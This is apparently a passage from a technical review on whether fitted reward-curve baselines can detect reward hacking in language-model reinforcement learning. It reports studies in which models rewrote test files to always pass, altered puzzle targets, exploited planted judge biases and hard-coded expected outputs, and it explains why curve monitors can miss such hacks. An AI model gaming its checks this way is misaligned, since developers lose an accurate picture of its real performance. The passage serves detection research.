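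The same theory suggests that hacking could leave no visible departure from the fitted curve. If the verifier accepts a hack, the equation treats it as one more valid strategy. A hack that the language model occasionally uses from the start would then raise the pass rate along the same smooth curve as an honest strategy. The researchers do not discuss this case. However, a hack that the model discovers partway through training would break the assumption that the library of strategies is fixed.

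### Forecasts that use more than the run's own curve

Shen and colleagues chose the log-linear law because their runs were too short for a ceiling to appear. They trained small language models on human chess games, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, where the verifier compares each move with a known solution. Training on chess took little enough compute that they could vary both stages, in 36 combinations covering four model sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

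They could fit ceilings only for the smallest models, which had 20 million parameters. They estimated that larger models would need roughly ten times more reinforcement learning compute per run. The ten runs at the smallest size had estimated ceilings between 0.12 and 0.47. Models with lower pre-training loss, which predicted chess games more accurately, had higher ceilings. In a straight-line fit, pre-training loss alone explained about 90% of the variation in the ceilings.

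A developer could also predict the curve's level from facts known before reinforcement learning begins, without waiting for the curve to bend. For the log-linear law, Shen and colleagues predicted the score at a fixed amount of compute from the pre-training loss, and the slope from the model size and the amount of pre-training data. To test this, they left out one run at a time, refitted these relationships to the other 35 runs and predicted the missing one. The typical error was 1.9 percentage points when they also had to estimate the pre-training loss, and 1.0 point when they used the measured loss. When they left out every run of the largest model size, the error on those runs rose to 4.8 points.

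Such a forecast is a reference-run baseline, but it follows a run's movement poorly. With the estimated loss, the median R² for a single run was −0.86, so in more than half of the runs a flat line at the run's own average would have fitted better. Shen and colleagues attribute this to runs whose scores hardly moved, where even a small error looks large. But those small movements matter for a detector. The chess verifier also leaves little room for hacking, so these runs could serve as clean references but don't show what a hacked run would look like. The researchers found a similar link between pre-training and later gains in a single model with a billion parameters, trained on maths text.

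*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) departs further from curve fitting by replacing the formula with a small neural network, trained to predict how a language model's accuracy develops during pre-training. The network learned from 144 pre-training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 datasets, with accuracy on 66 tasks. Given the first 20% of a new run, it predicted the remaining 80% with a mean absolute error of 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves fitted separately to each task.

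That comparison favours the logistic curves, because Hu and colleagues gave them the true future loss, which a real forecaster would not have. It also does not test the S-curve used in reinforcement learning. That curve maps compute to a pass rate, while the logistic curves convert a model's average prediction loss into accuracy. The result does show that a flexible predictor trained on many past runs can forecast from an early stage, and that a single formula may not suit every task. The error of the logistic curves was about four times as large on models from unfamiliar families as on new runs of familiar ones.

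The network also gives a range for each prediction, and an alarm would need that range. The range meant to contain 80% of the later measurements contained 77.6% of them. Nobody appears to have trained such a predictor on reinforcement learning runs, which would require a large collection of runs, all checked for hacking.

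## How large must a departure be to stand out from noise?

Honest runs also deviate from their fitted curves, so a departure is evidence of hacking only if it is larger than the deviations seen in honest runs. Some of that deviation comes from grading a limited sample of answers, and some from fitting a curve to a limited range of data. The largest part usually comes from training itself, because two runs of the same recipe reach different final scores. Grading error is under half a percentage point in the setup of Khatri and colleagues. A monitor with data from only three earlier runs of a recipe may have to allow for a deviation of seven points.

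### Grading error

The *standard error* of a measured pass rate is its typical distance from the rate that unlimited sampling would give. For n independent answers and a true pass rate p, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at p = 0.5. With 16,000 answers it is at most 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. At that maximum, about one measurement in 20 would miss the true rate by more than 0.8 points, and a jump of half a point between two consecutive measurements could easily be noise.

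The true standard error is somewhat lower because the 1,000 problems are fixed and differ in difficulty. If the model passes half of them 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, the overall pass rate is 60% and the standard error is 0.31 points.

Using a different set of problems would add a larger error. In the same example, drawing 1,000 new problems from the same source would give a standard error of about one point, and sampling more answers per problem would hardly reduce it. A reference-run baseline should therefore use the same held-out problems as the run under examination. Small benchmarks are noisier even if the problems never change, since thirty problems with 16 answers each give a standard error of up to 2.3 points.

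Grading error also inflates any ceiling defined as the best score so far. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* uses this definition as a fallback for unstable runs. If a run has levelled off and each measurement has an independent error of 0.4 points, the highest of 20 measurements is on average about 0.7 points above the true level.

### How grading error reaches the asymptote

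Small measurement errors can cause a large error in the fitted asymptote, depending on where the fitting window ends. The following calculation uses Khatri and colleagues' standard run, again assuming R0 = 0.25. It also assumes that the S-curve is exactly the right formula and that measurements are taken every 150 GPU-hours from 1,500 onwards, each with an independent error of 0.4 points.

| Fitting window ends at | Measurements | Standard error of A from grading alone |
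|---|---|---|
| 4,000 GPU-hours | 17 | about 2.8 points |
| 8,000 GPU-hours | 44 | about 0.4 points |

Doubling the window cuts the error sevenfold, mainly because the later measurements cover the bend in the curve.

These figures set a lower limit on a meaningful departure from a within-run baseline. A single measurement taken late in the run has an error of 0.4 points, which adds to the error of the forecast. To fall outside a 95% range, the measurement would have to lie more than about 1.1 points from the forecast after a fit to 8,000 GPU-hours, or more than about 5.5 points after a fit to 4,000. Any drift in training after the fitting window, or any fault in the formula, raises both thresholds.

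Khatri and colleagues refitted their 100,000 GPU-hour run on four windows, and the fitted values changed little. A stayed between 0.645 and 0.655, a range of two steps on their search grid, and B stayed between 1.56 and 1.70. However, three of the windows end at 50,000 GPU-hours and share nearly all their data, so their agreement is weak evidence. All four also end at least 4.6 midpoints into the run, so they show only that a late fit is insensitive to its starting point. The calculation above suggests that an early fit would be much less stable.

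### What three runs can support

Khatri and colleagues trained the ScaleRL recipe three times to see how much the fitted parameters vary. The asymptotes varied by at most ±0.015, and the researchers took 0.02 as a reasonable error margin. If the standard deviation was about 1.5 points, grading error accounts for only about 7% of the variance in fits that end at 8,000 GPU-hours. The rest must come mostly from training, where each run samples different answers and so makes different updates, which change the answers the model samples next.

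The margin of 0.02 describes Khatri and colleagues' three runs. A monitor needs a range for the next run's result, which statisticians call a *prediction interval*. A 95% prediction interval should contain the next result 95% of the time.

To illustrate the difference, suppose the three asymptotes lay at −0.015, 0 and +0.015 around their mean and that asymptotes follow a normal distribution. These are assumed values, chosen to match the published range. The interval then grows in three steps:

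1. The sample standard deviation is 0.015. If this were exactly right and the true mean were known, 95% of runs would fall within 1.96 × 0.015 = 0.029 of the mean.
2. The average of three runs is only an estimate of the true mean. Allowing for its error multiplies the width by √(1 + 1/3) = 1.155, which gives 0.034.
3. Three runs also give a poor estimate of the standard deviation. Student's t distribution, which corrects for this, replaces 1.96 with 4.30 and brings the interval to about ±0.07.

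If three runs average 0.610 with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, a fourth could end anywhere between about 0.54 and 0.68 without being unusual. The range is this wide mostly because three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. A measured value of 1.5 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.8 to 9.4 points.

More runs would help, although the benefit shrinks quickly. This table keeps the standard deviation at 1.5 points and changes only the number of runs:

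| Earlier runs of the recipe | 95% prediction interval for the next run |
|---|---|
| 2 | ±23 points |
| 3 | ±7.5 points |
| 5 | ±4.6 points |
| 10 | ±3.6 points |
| 20 | ±3.2 points |

*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning in simulated environments, shows the same pattern with real runs. It reports the 95% confidence interval for the average score, which differs from a prediction interval but narrows in a similar way as runs are added. Averaged over tasks, the half-width of the interval fell from about 90% of the mean with two runs to 40% with three and 22% with five. The agents were far simpler than language models, so the pattern applies to language models but the specific percentages do not.

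The 0.02 margin is also narrow for its original purpose of deciding whether two recipes differ. If the true standard deviation were 1.5 points, two runs of the same recipe would differ by more than two points about a third of the time.

The normal distribution is itself a generous assumption. Some recipes occasionally collapse, and three successful runs say little about how often that happens.

### Other measurements of variation between runs

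Several groups have repeated reinforcement learning runs of language models with different random seeds, which determine the random choices made in training. Most used GRPO, an algorithm that scores each answer against the others to the same problem. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports final scores averaged over six maths benchmarks, and *QLPO* (2026) averages over five benchmarks. *PRIOR* (2026) applied the same training to two different starting models, teaching them to answer questions about images with the help of tools. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained models to write programs and measured their success throughout training.

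The last column of the table is calculated from the published standard deviations. With three runs, the prediction interval extends about five standard deviations on each side.

| Source | Model and score | Standard deviation over three runs (points) | 95% interval for a fourth run (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 1.5 billion parameters, maths | 0.46 | ±2.3 |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | 7 billion, maths | 0.44 | ±2.2 |
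| *QLPO* | 3 billion, five benchmarks | 0.7 | ±3.5 |
| *QLPO* | 7 billion, five benchmarks | 0.5 | ±2.5 |
| *PRIOR* | 7 billion, images, first starting model | 0.19 | ±0.9 |
| *PRIOR* | 7 billion, images, second starting model | 1.08 | ±5.4 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 32 billion, programming | up to 0.5 | up to ±2.5 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | 7 billion, programming | about 0.7 to 1.0 | ±3.5 to ±5.0 |

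These standard deviations are smaller than the 1.5 points assumed above. They describe directly measured scores, whereas an asymptote is extrapolated and includes the error of the fit. Averaging over benchmarks also hides variation. In the noisier of the two *PRIOR* settings, the standard deviation was 0.75 points on one chart-reading benchmark and 3.36 on another, compared with 1.08 overall.

*Correctness vs Efficiency* comes closest to what a monitor would need, because it compares whole curves. Its runs at 32 billion parameters stayed close together throughout training. This is encouraging for programming, where forecasts from fitted curves have been least reliable.

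A developer could narrow the intervals by assuming that similar recipes vary equally and pooling their results. Pooling the four GRPO settings from *The Illusion of Diversity* and *QLPO* gives a standard deviation of about 0.54 points and an interval of only ±1.4. The two *PRIOR* settings cast some doubt on the assumption, since one varied more than five times as much as the other. This evidence is inconclusive, though, because with three runs each, a ratio at least this lopsided would appear about 6% of the time even if the true spreads were equal.

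Two further studies separate variation in training from noise in evaluation. *WinDOM* (2026) trained a small model three times, from an identical starting point, to locate items on a computer screen. Its evaluation always took the model's most likely answer, so grading the same model twice gave the same score. Training therefore accounted for all of the difference between the three runs, which was up to 0.9 points on problems like those in training. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) studied simple agents that navigate grid worlds. Evaluation noise explained 16% of the variance between seeds for one network design and 37% for another.

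For each grid-world run, a yes-or-no rule used a noisy score to decide whether the agent had acquired the task. Re-evaluating the same saved agents with new random draws changed the verdict for 8 of 30 runs. A hacking alarm also turns a score into a verdict, and it would be least reliable for runs near its threshold.

### Why B and C_mid are harder to compare than A

The asymptote A has a natural scale, and a long run gets close to it, so anyone can check the estimate. B and C_mid describe how a run approaches the asymptote, and their fitted values depend on the fitted A.

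Four of the runs that Khatri and colleagues report illustrate this. They changed the number of answers per problem while keeping the total batch the same, and they judged the resulting curves essentially unchanged. The fitted parameters were:

| Answers per problem | A | B | C_mid (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.585 | 2.44 | 2,542 |
| 16 | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| 24 | 0.590 | 2.22 | 3,054 |
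| 32 | 0.595 | 2.07 | 2,936 |

The highest asymptote, A, is 4% above the lowest, but the highest B is 27% above the lowest. Ranking the runs by A gives exactly the opposite order to ranking them by B. The trade-off between ceiling and steepness that affects early fits would produce this pattern. At 8,000 GPU-hours, with R0 = 0.25 assumed, the four fitted curves differ by only two points.

Khatri and colleagues give a related reason for not stating an error margin for B. The margin can differ between algorithms with different asymptotes. They therefore compare B under a shared A only for runs whose separately fitted asymptotes are within 0.02 of each other.

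The midpoint has another problem, because GPU-hours depend on the length of the model's answers. In *QLPO*, average answer length varied between seeds by about 12%, while accuracy varied by less than a point. If compute per step varied by the same 12%, two runs that had learned equally well after the same number of steps would have used different numbers of GPU-hours. This would look like a departure of two points around the midpoint of the standard run, where the curve is steep, and 0.2 points at 16,000 GPU-hours. A monitoring rule therefore needs a wider tolerance in the steep part of the curve than near the ceiling.

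Even very precise data may not determine the parameters. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) shows this for pre-training power laws, using artificial data that resembled a single power law but came from two joined together. Starting the fitting software from two different points gave two sets of parameters whose errors differed by less than 0.12%. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the two fits differed in compute efficiency by a factor of 74.6. A monitor would do better to compare predicted pass rates at a given amount of compute than to use B and C_mid.

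### Why successive departures are correlated

Successive measurements are not independent, so ten in a row above the fitted curve are weaker evidence of a real departure than they would be if they were. If each measurement had an independent, even chance of lying above or below the curve, such a run would happen about once in 1,000 tries.

Departures from the curve at different steps are correlated for two reasons. First, every prediction comes from the same fit. If the fitted asymptote is one point too low, all the late measurements will tend to lie above the curve, and taking more of them will not correct the error. Second, the model at step 1,100 is the model at step 1,000 after 100 more small updates, so a lucky stretch of training before step 1,000 still raises the score at step 1,100. Grading error does not persist, because the model writes new answers for each measurement.

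Correlation reduces the information in a series. If neighbouring departures have a correlation r that fades steadily with distance, n measurements give roughly as much information as n × (1 − r)/(1 + r) independent ones. With r = 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration, 40 measurements are equivalent to between four and five independent ones. If each departure has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average of 40 has a standard error of 0.24 points, compared with 0.08 if they were independent.

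Smoothing also correlates neighbouring points. *Surprising Success, Repeated Failure* (2026) plots training rewards as a 15-step moving average, so neighbouring points share 14 of their 15 steps. The averaging makes a graph easier to read, but a monitor that treated the smoothed points as independent observations would greatly overstate the statistical significance of a departure.

When Huang and colleagues fitted curves to single training runs, they used a moving-block bootstrap to account for correlation. It resamples stretches of neighbouring points together, which preserves much of the dependence between them. A monitor could apply the same method to the departures within its fitting window. The window would need to be long enough to hold many separate blocks, but the early fits that would be most useful for catching hacking have few measurements.

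### What a bootstrap leaves out

Shen and colleagues put intervals around fitted asymptotes with a *parametric bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by simulating new data from the fitted curve. They applied it to the ten small chess models whose ceilings they could fit. The method works as follows:

1. Fit the S-curve to the run's measured scores.
2. Simulate a new set of scores by adding random noise to the fitted curve.
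3. Fit the S-curve to the simulated scores and record the asymptote.
4. Repeat the simulation and refitting 500 times.
5. Report the range that contains the middle 90% of the recorded asymptotes.

The interval shows how much the asymptote would change if only the noise changed. Every simulated run is generated from the S-curve, so the interval does not reflect the possibility that the S-curve is the wrong formula. The choice of formula moved one forecast ceiling from 0.645 to 1.00. The interval also omits variation between training runs. Each of the ten models had a different amount of pre-training, and the simulations do not show where a second run from the same starting point would have ended. Shen and colleagues fixed R0 at the score before reinforcement learning, so the interval omits any error in that score too.

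A monitor that treated such an interval as the normal range for new runs would raise too many false alarms. Testing forecasts on runs left out of the fit gives a more realistic estimate of the error, because a real run contains every source of variation. Shen and colleagues tested their log-linear law on two model sizes left out of the fit. When the pre-training loss was also estimated, the typical error was between 0.5 and 0.9 points for the two runs with 32 million parameters, but 3.2 and 3.7 points for the two with 410 million. Both sizes lie inside the range that the law covered, so the larger errors did not come from extrapolating to bigger models.

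### Choosing a score that follows a smooth trend

The amount of noise also depends on what the vertical axis measures. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* compared two scores, mean return (the average total reward per game) and an Elo rating like those used in chess, for agents trained on the video games Starpilot and Craftax.

Starpilot and Craftax are single-player games, so the researchers had every agent play the same fixed set of game instances and compared the agents in pairs. The agent with the higher return won each instance, and a tie counted as half a win. A statistical model then converted the win rates into ratings relative to an agent that acts at random. Each setting had ten runs with different seeds.

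The researchers trained separate agents with different compute budgets, so their trend lines connect the best results at each budget and do not follow a single run over time. They fitted a log-linear law to the Elo scores from 10^15 to 10^17 FLOPs, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and tested the forecasts at larger budgets:

| Game | Compute (FLOPs) | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo | Error as a win rate |
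|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 10^18 | 1,151.5 | 1,110.7 | +5.84% |
| Craftax | 10^18 | 2,043.0 | 2,087.5 | −6.37% |
| Starpilot | 10^19 | 1,392.5 | 1,312.3 | +11.34% |
| Craftax | 10^19 | 2,266.8 | 2,185.9 | +11.44% |

The last column expresses the difference in ratings as a difference in win rate. An error of +5.84% means that an agent with the predicted rating would beat the actual agent 55.84% of the time instead of 50%. At 10^18 FLOPs, the Starpilot error is about a sixth of the gain the law predicts for a tenfold increase in compute.

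Mean return did worse than Elo in both games. In Starpilot the same kind of law fitted the existing data well but extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax it did not fit even the existing data. The researchers attribute the difference to rewards that do not track learning smoothly. When a game gives rewards in large, uneven amounts, one new skill can make the average return jump, while Elo depends only on who won each instance.

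That smoothness would be a drawback in a hacking detector. Suppose two agents are equally good, except that one has found a hack that wins on 5% of the instances and earns ten times the usual return there. Its mean return rises by 45%, but its win rate against the other agent rises only from 50% to 52.5%, or about 17 Elo points. The Elo score leaves out most of the jump that a monitor would want to see. It is also a relative measure with no direct link to the task, as the researchers acknowledge, so a monitor cannot tell from a departure of 80 Elo points how many tasks an agent has cheated on.

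The pass rate avoids part of this difficulty. Each answer either passes or fails, so no single hack can earn ten times the usual reward, and a departure can be converted directly into a number of answers. If the pass rate on 16,000 answers is three percentage points above the forecast, the verifier has accepted 480 more answers than expected, and someone can read a sample of them.

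## What does reward hacking do to the reward curve?

Reward hacking can push a run's reward above its fitted curve, hold it below, or leave it on the curve. Which of these happens depends on how many honest passes the hacks replace.

Let H be the share of answers that pass honestly and K the hack share, so that the pass rate is R = H + K. Suppose the baseline is clean, meaning that it predicts H*, the pass rate the run would have reached without hacking. Then

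departure = K − (H* − H)

The term in brackets is the share of honest passes the run has lost. Suppose the forecast is 60% and the hack share is 30%. If honest passes fall to 45%, the pass rate is 75%, which is 15 points above the forecast. If they fall to 30%, the pass rate is 60% and matches the forecast, although half of the passes are hacks. If they fall to 20%, the pass rate is 50%, which is ten points below the forecast.

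### How a hack can leave no trace

Suppose the model answers a problem honestly and correctly with probability h, passes by hacking with probability k, and fails otherwise. Its pass probability is p = h + k. An honest pass and a hacked pass both earn 1, and a failure earns 0, so the average reward is p and a passing answer scores 1 − p above average.

In the simplest model of training, each probability grows in proportion to its own size and its advantage over the average:

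dh/dt = h(1 − p)

dk/dt = k(1 − p)

Here t measures training progress. Honest answers and hacks grow by the same percentage at every moment, so the ratio of h to k never changes. Adding the two equations gives

dp/dt = p(1 − p)

and the solution is the ordinary S-curve

p(t) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p0)/p0) × e^(−t))

where p0 is the pass probability at the start. The curve reaches one half at t = ln((1 − p0)/p0). Only the total p appears in it, so the split between honest answers and hacks has no effect on the shape.

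For example, a problem that starts with h = 0.15 and k = 0.05 follows the same curve as one that starts with h = 0.20 and no hacks. Both pass rates climb from 20% towards 100%. But on the problem with hacks, a quarter of the passes are hacks throughout training, so true performance levels off at 75%.

This curve is logistic in t, whereas the formula of Khatri and colleagues is logistic in log compute. The two coincide if t = B × ln(C) plus a constant, where C is compute. Relaxing this assumption about training changes the timing of the curves below but not the argument about the ratio.

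The fixed ratio has some theoretical support. In the model of strategy choice in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a very small penalty for moving away from the starting model is enough to preserve that model's relative probabilities for the rewarded strategies after training converges. With no penalty, the trained model ends up using only the rewarded strategy that was most likely at the start.

The collapse would not show in the curve either. If training follows the plain policy gradient, with one adjustable score for each of the three kinds of answer, log(h/k) changes at the rate (h − k)(1 − p), so the more common way of passing displaces the other. The total, p, grows at the rate (1 − p)²(p² + h² + k²), which is always between 1.5 and 2 times p²(1 − p)². Runs that end up all hacks and runs that end up all honest therefore produce nearly the same S-shaped curve.

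### When hacks cause a second rise

Problems differ, and a hack matters most on those the model cannot solve. Suppose the model can solve 60% of the problems, with a starting pass probability of 0.2 on each. It can pass the other 40% only by hacking, and it starts with a hack probability of 0.001. If each problem follows the S-curve above independently, the overall pass rate is

R(t) = 0.6 / (1 + 4e^(−t)) + 0.4 / (1 + 999e^(−t))

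The honest part reaches its midpoint at t = ln 4, about 1.4, and the hacked part at t = ln 999, about 6.9.

| t | Honest passes | Hacked passes | Pass rate | Rise since the previous row (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0% | 0.0% | 12.0% | |
| 1 | 24.3% | 0.1% | 24.4% | 12.3 |
| 2 | 38.9% | 0.3% | 39.2% | 14.8 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 0.8% | 50.8% | 11.6 |
| 4 | 55.9% | 2.1% | 58.0% | 7.2 |
| 5 | 58.4% | 5.2% | 63.6% | 5.6 |
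| 6 | 59.4% | 11.5% | 70.9% | 7.3 |
| 7 | 59.8% | 20.9% | 80.7% | 9.8 |
| 8 | 59.9% | 30.0% | 89.9% | 9.2 |
| 9 | 60.0% | 35.6% | 95.6% | 5.7 |

The pass rate's growth slows as it nears 60%, then speeds up again as the rate rises toward 100%. No honest passes are lost, so the overshoot equals the whole hack share. The overshoot first exceeds 7.5 points, the margin that three earlier runs of a recipe can support, between t = 5 and t = 6.

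The compute between the two rises depends on how t relates to compute. If t follows log compute with B = 1.92, the value for Khatri and colleagues' standard run, the hacked part reaches its midpoint at about 18 times the compute of the honest part. That run had its midpoint at 2,542 GPU-hours, so the hacked part would reach its midpoint at about 45,000 GPU-hours, but training stopped at 16,000. If t is proportional to compute, the hacked part reaches its midpoint at only five times the compute of the honest part.

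GRPO probably shortens the gap further, because dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes larger advantages. A single passing answer among 16 has an advantage of +3.9, compared with +1.7 each when four pass. In the continuous version of the calculation, p grows at the rate √(p(1 − p)), and the hacked curve reaches its midpoint after 2.3 times as much training time as the honest one.

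These smooth equations also leave out the randomness of sampling. With a hack probability of 0.001 and 16 answers per problem, each visit to a problem has only a 1.6% chance of producing a hack to reinforce. The second rise should therefore start at different points in different runs of the same recipe.

### Measured overshoots

To see these effects in a real run, researchers need a reward that the model can cheat and a true score that it cannot. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) builds such a setting from an arithmetic game. The model has to combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target, and it can edit both the solution file and the test file. The training reward depends on whether the test returns "True", plus a small reward for correct formatting. A separate check, hidden from training, compares the expression with the original puzzle.

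Khalifa and colleagues first fine-tuned several models on 15,599 solutions written by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which cheated. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning. In the models that hacked, reward kept climbing while true performance stalled or collapsed. The clearest case was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. By the end of training, it hacked 96.3% of the time when it gave its most likely answer and 85.0% of the time when it sampled more freely, almost always by rewriting the test to accept anything.

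The same experiment included a clean run for comparison, in which the researchers removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning and repeated the reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero, and true performance settled at about 78%. If the hack rates are shares of all answers and the sampling was comparable, the hacked run passed between 85% and 100% of the time, 7 to 22 points above the clean run, while its true performance was at most 15%, at least 63 points below. The overshoot understated the damage because most of the hacks replaced passes the model would otherwise have earned honestly.

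Hacking began at different stages of learning in different models. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it began as true performance levelled off, much as in the table above. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, true performance fell when hacking began. The fixed ratio cannot explain this fall, since honest answers and hacks earned the same reward. A likely reason is that reinforcing a hack on a puzzle the model cannot solve also makes the hack more likely on puzzles it can solve.

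A similar divergence appears when language models judge open-ended tasks. In a study of rewards based on written rubrics, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with two judges. One scored the quality of the answer, and the other added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a planted feature, such as self-praise or a particular phrase. The training reward was the sum of the two scores, and the quality score alone was the clean reward. The researchers planted four kinds of bias in each of two datasets, one on following instructions and one on healthcare.

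In six of the eight settings, the training reward kept rising after the onset of hacking while the clean reward flattened or fell. In the other two, the model never learned to exploit the bias. The table gives the training step that Wang and colleagues took as the onset and each model's score on a related benchmark after training. The model scored 31.7 on the instruction benchmark and 42.8 on the healthcare benchmark before training, and 33.3 and 47.4 after training with no planted bias.

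| Dataset and planted bias | Onset (step) | Plausible range for the onset | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, favoured words | 116 | 115–161 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 27.3 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 23.7 |
| Healthcare, polite tone | 68 | 68–79 | 43.2 |
| Healthcare, favoured words | 91 | 91–95 | 44.4 |
| Healthcare, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 36.1 |

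All three hacked models on the instruction dataset finished below their starting score. The self-praise runs had the latest onset on each dataset and the lowest final score.

Wang and colleagues placed the onset of hacking where the bonus added between 0.08 and 0.12 to the average reward and the feature was also common among the highest-scoring answers. This was later than the first hacked answer, since between 16% and 24% of answers were already earning the bonus by then. A curve of the total reward would rise by about 0.1 only if the clean reward held steady.

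In these runs a hack can earn more than an honest answer. If an honest answer earns 1 and a hack earns c, the logarithm of k/h changes at the rate c − 1. The ratio is therefore constant when the rewards are equal and grows when hacks earn a bonus, so a larger bonus should make hacking spread faster. But when Wang and colleagues tried bonuses of 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0, the format bias took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers in every case. They attribute the slow pace to the difficulty of the format, which the model could produce on request only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three features. GRPO's scaling of rewards may also have cancelled part of the difference between bonuses.

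How fast a hack spreads affects how easy it is to see. In five of the six runs, use of the planted feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of the onset, which might appear as a distinct second rise. The format run drifted upwards slowly, and a fitted curve could absorb that.

### Hacks that lower the curve

A hack that earns only part of the reward can delay the honest solution. Suppose a hack starts with probability 0.2 on some problem and earns 0.5, while the honest solution starts with probability 0.0001 and earns 1. In the simple model, the average reward is 0.42 at t = 6, 0.48 at t = 8 and 0.52 at t = 10, so the curve appears to level off at one half. The honest solution becomes as common as the hack only at t = 15.2. Without the hack, it would have reached half of all answers at t = 9.2.

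In practice the plateau could be permanent, because training samples a limited number of answers. Once nearly all of them use the hack, the model may never write the rare honest solution that would earn more reward.

Partial credit for hacks can also be deliberate. Khalifa and colleagues cut the reward for a detected hack to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25 in some runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking fell below 20%, and it fell faster with larger penalties. True performance recovered and kept improving. This agrees with the formula, under which hacks become less common relative to honest solutions whenever c is below 1. Honest solutions in these runs were common enough to replace the hacks, unlike the honest solution in the example above.

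A hack can also earn full reward but work on only some problems. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with no fine-tuning beforehand, changed the puzzle and never touched the test file. Given the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57, it failed to find a solution, computed 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175, and rewrote the target as 175. Its hack share levelled off at about 60%.

The hack share levelled off lower in other small models. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating. With 5%, the hack share settled at about 19% in Qwen2.5-3B and 40% in Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, compared with 45% to 52% at the higher proportions. In Llama-3.2-3B, it reached about 80% at all three proportions, though at different speeds.

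The pass rate can keep rising after the hack share plateaus, since honest passes may still be growing. It stalls below its forecast only if hacking prevents more honest passes than it adds hacked ones. That could happen if the hackable problems were the ones that taught a skill needed for other problems. Neither Khalifa and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues describe such a case, so the evidence for overshoots is much better than the evidence that hacking causes early plateaus.

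### Why held-out problems do not help

When the flaw is in the verifier, hacks also work on held-out problems. In the arithmetic game, code that makes the test return "True" passes for any numbers and any target.

Models that learn to hack one task can also hack a different benchmark in another way. After training on the arithmetic game, Khalifa and colleagues gave their models programming exercises from HumanEval, a standard benchmark, and showed them a few of the tests. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share that a language-model monitor judged to be hacks rose from 4% before any training to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These solutions copied the expected outputs into the code, whereas in the game the models had learned to override the test. The monitor's labels agreed only moderately to substantially with human ones, so the exact percentages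 are uncertain.

Held-out problems help when the flaw is in the training problems. In the maths task of *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, each problem contains the correct answer disguised as an identification number, and a model that learns to copy it stops improving on problems without the leak. A held-out set picked at random from the same collection would contain the same leak, so the test needs either problems with the leak removed or a stricter verifier.

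*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pre-training, reaches the same conclusion from experience. It treats a score that rises while the model gets worse as a basic monitoring failure, and it recommends measuring accuracy separately as the only defence. A fitted curve can at most suggest when to make that measurement.

### How an early hack becomes part of the baseline

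If hacking starts inside the fitting window, a within-run baseline includes it in the fit, and the example with the two midpoints shows how much this raises the forecast. The table below shows fits of a simple S-curve with a lower level of zero to the pass rates at the start, middle and end of the window. The true ceiling without hacking is 60%, and the run eventually reaches 100%.

| Fitting window ends at t | Hack share at that time | Forecast asymptote | Eventual overshoot (points) |
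|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 63% | 37 |
| 5 | 5% | 67% | 33 |
| 6 | 12% | 74% | 26 |
| 7 | 21% | 85% | 15 |
| 8 | 30% | 95% | 5 |

A fit that ends at t = 4 shows nearly the whole overshoot. A fit that ends at t = 8 shows only five points of it, which is within the normal range for a baseline built from three runs. Extra measurements usually make a forecast more precise, but here they make it worse at detecting reward hacking because they are contaminated by it.

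Some hacks start so early that no window could exclude them. In the maths task with leaked answers, hacks made up more than 90% of the model's passing answers by about step 20. With a measurement every 100 steps, hacks would already have taken over by the first measurement after the start of training. The curve would rise quickly at first and then plateau, as it does in many runs without hacking.

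In the arithmetic game, the models that hacked after fine-tuning started within 100 steps, roughly one pass through the training problems. A monitor that discarded the first pass, as Khatri and colleagues did, would start fitting the curve after hacking had begun. *What Broke & Why* also reports that reward curves trailed the models' actual abilities by about 50 to 100 steps, so a model may already have learned a hack while its curve still looks normal.

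The comparison with the 78% run shows that a clean reference run avoids the contamination. But that comparison depended on a true score to confirm that the reference run was not hacking.

### Why the timing varies between runs

The best measurements of when hacking takes over come from the 325 coding runs of Deng and colleagues. In most of these runs, the prompt names run_tests() as the function that will evaluate the solution but doesn't include its definition. The model can define its own version, and the verifier will run it. Code that compiles earns 0.5, and passing either the real tests or the model's own version earns another 3, so a hack can earn the same 3.5 as an honest solution.

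Equal rewards would keep the ratio of hacks to honest solutions constant if each problem learned alone. In the recorded runs, hacks often grew from rare to more than half of all answers, which again points to learning that spreads between problems. Deng and colleagues built this spread into their simulator, which works as follows:

1. For each problem, estimate the starting probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else.
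2. Sample answers from these probabilities for the problems in the next training batch.
3. Score each answer against the others for the same problem, as GRPO does.
4. Use the scores to raise or lower the probabilities on every problem, including those outside the batch. The size of each effect comes from fitting the simulator to earlier runs.
5. Repeat until the end of training, then start again. A hundred repetitions give a range of possible onsets.

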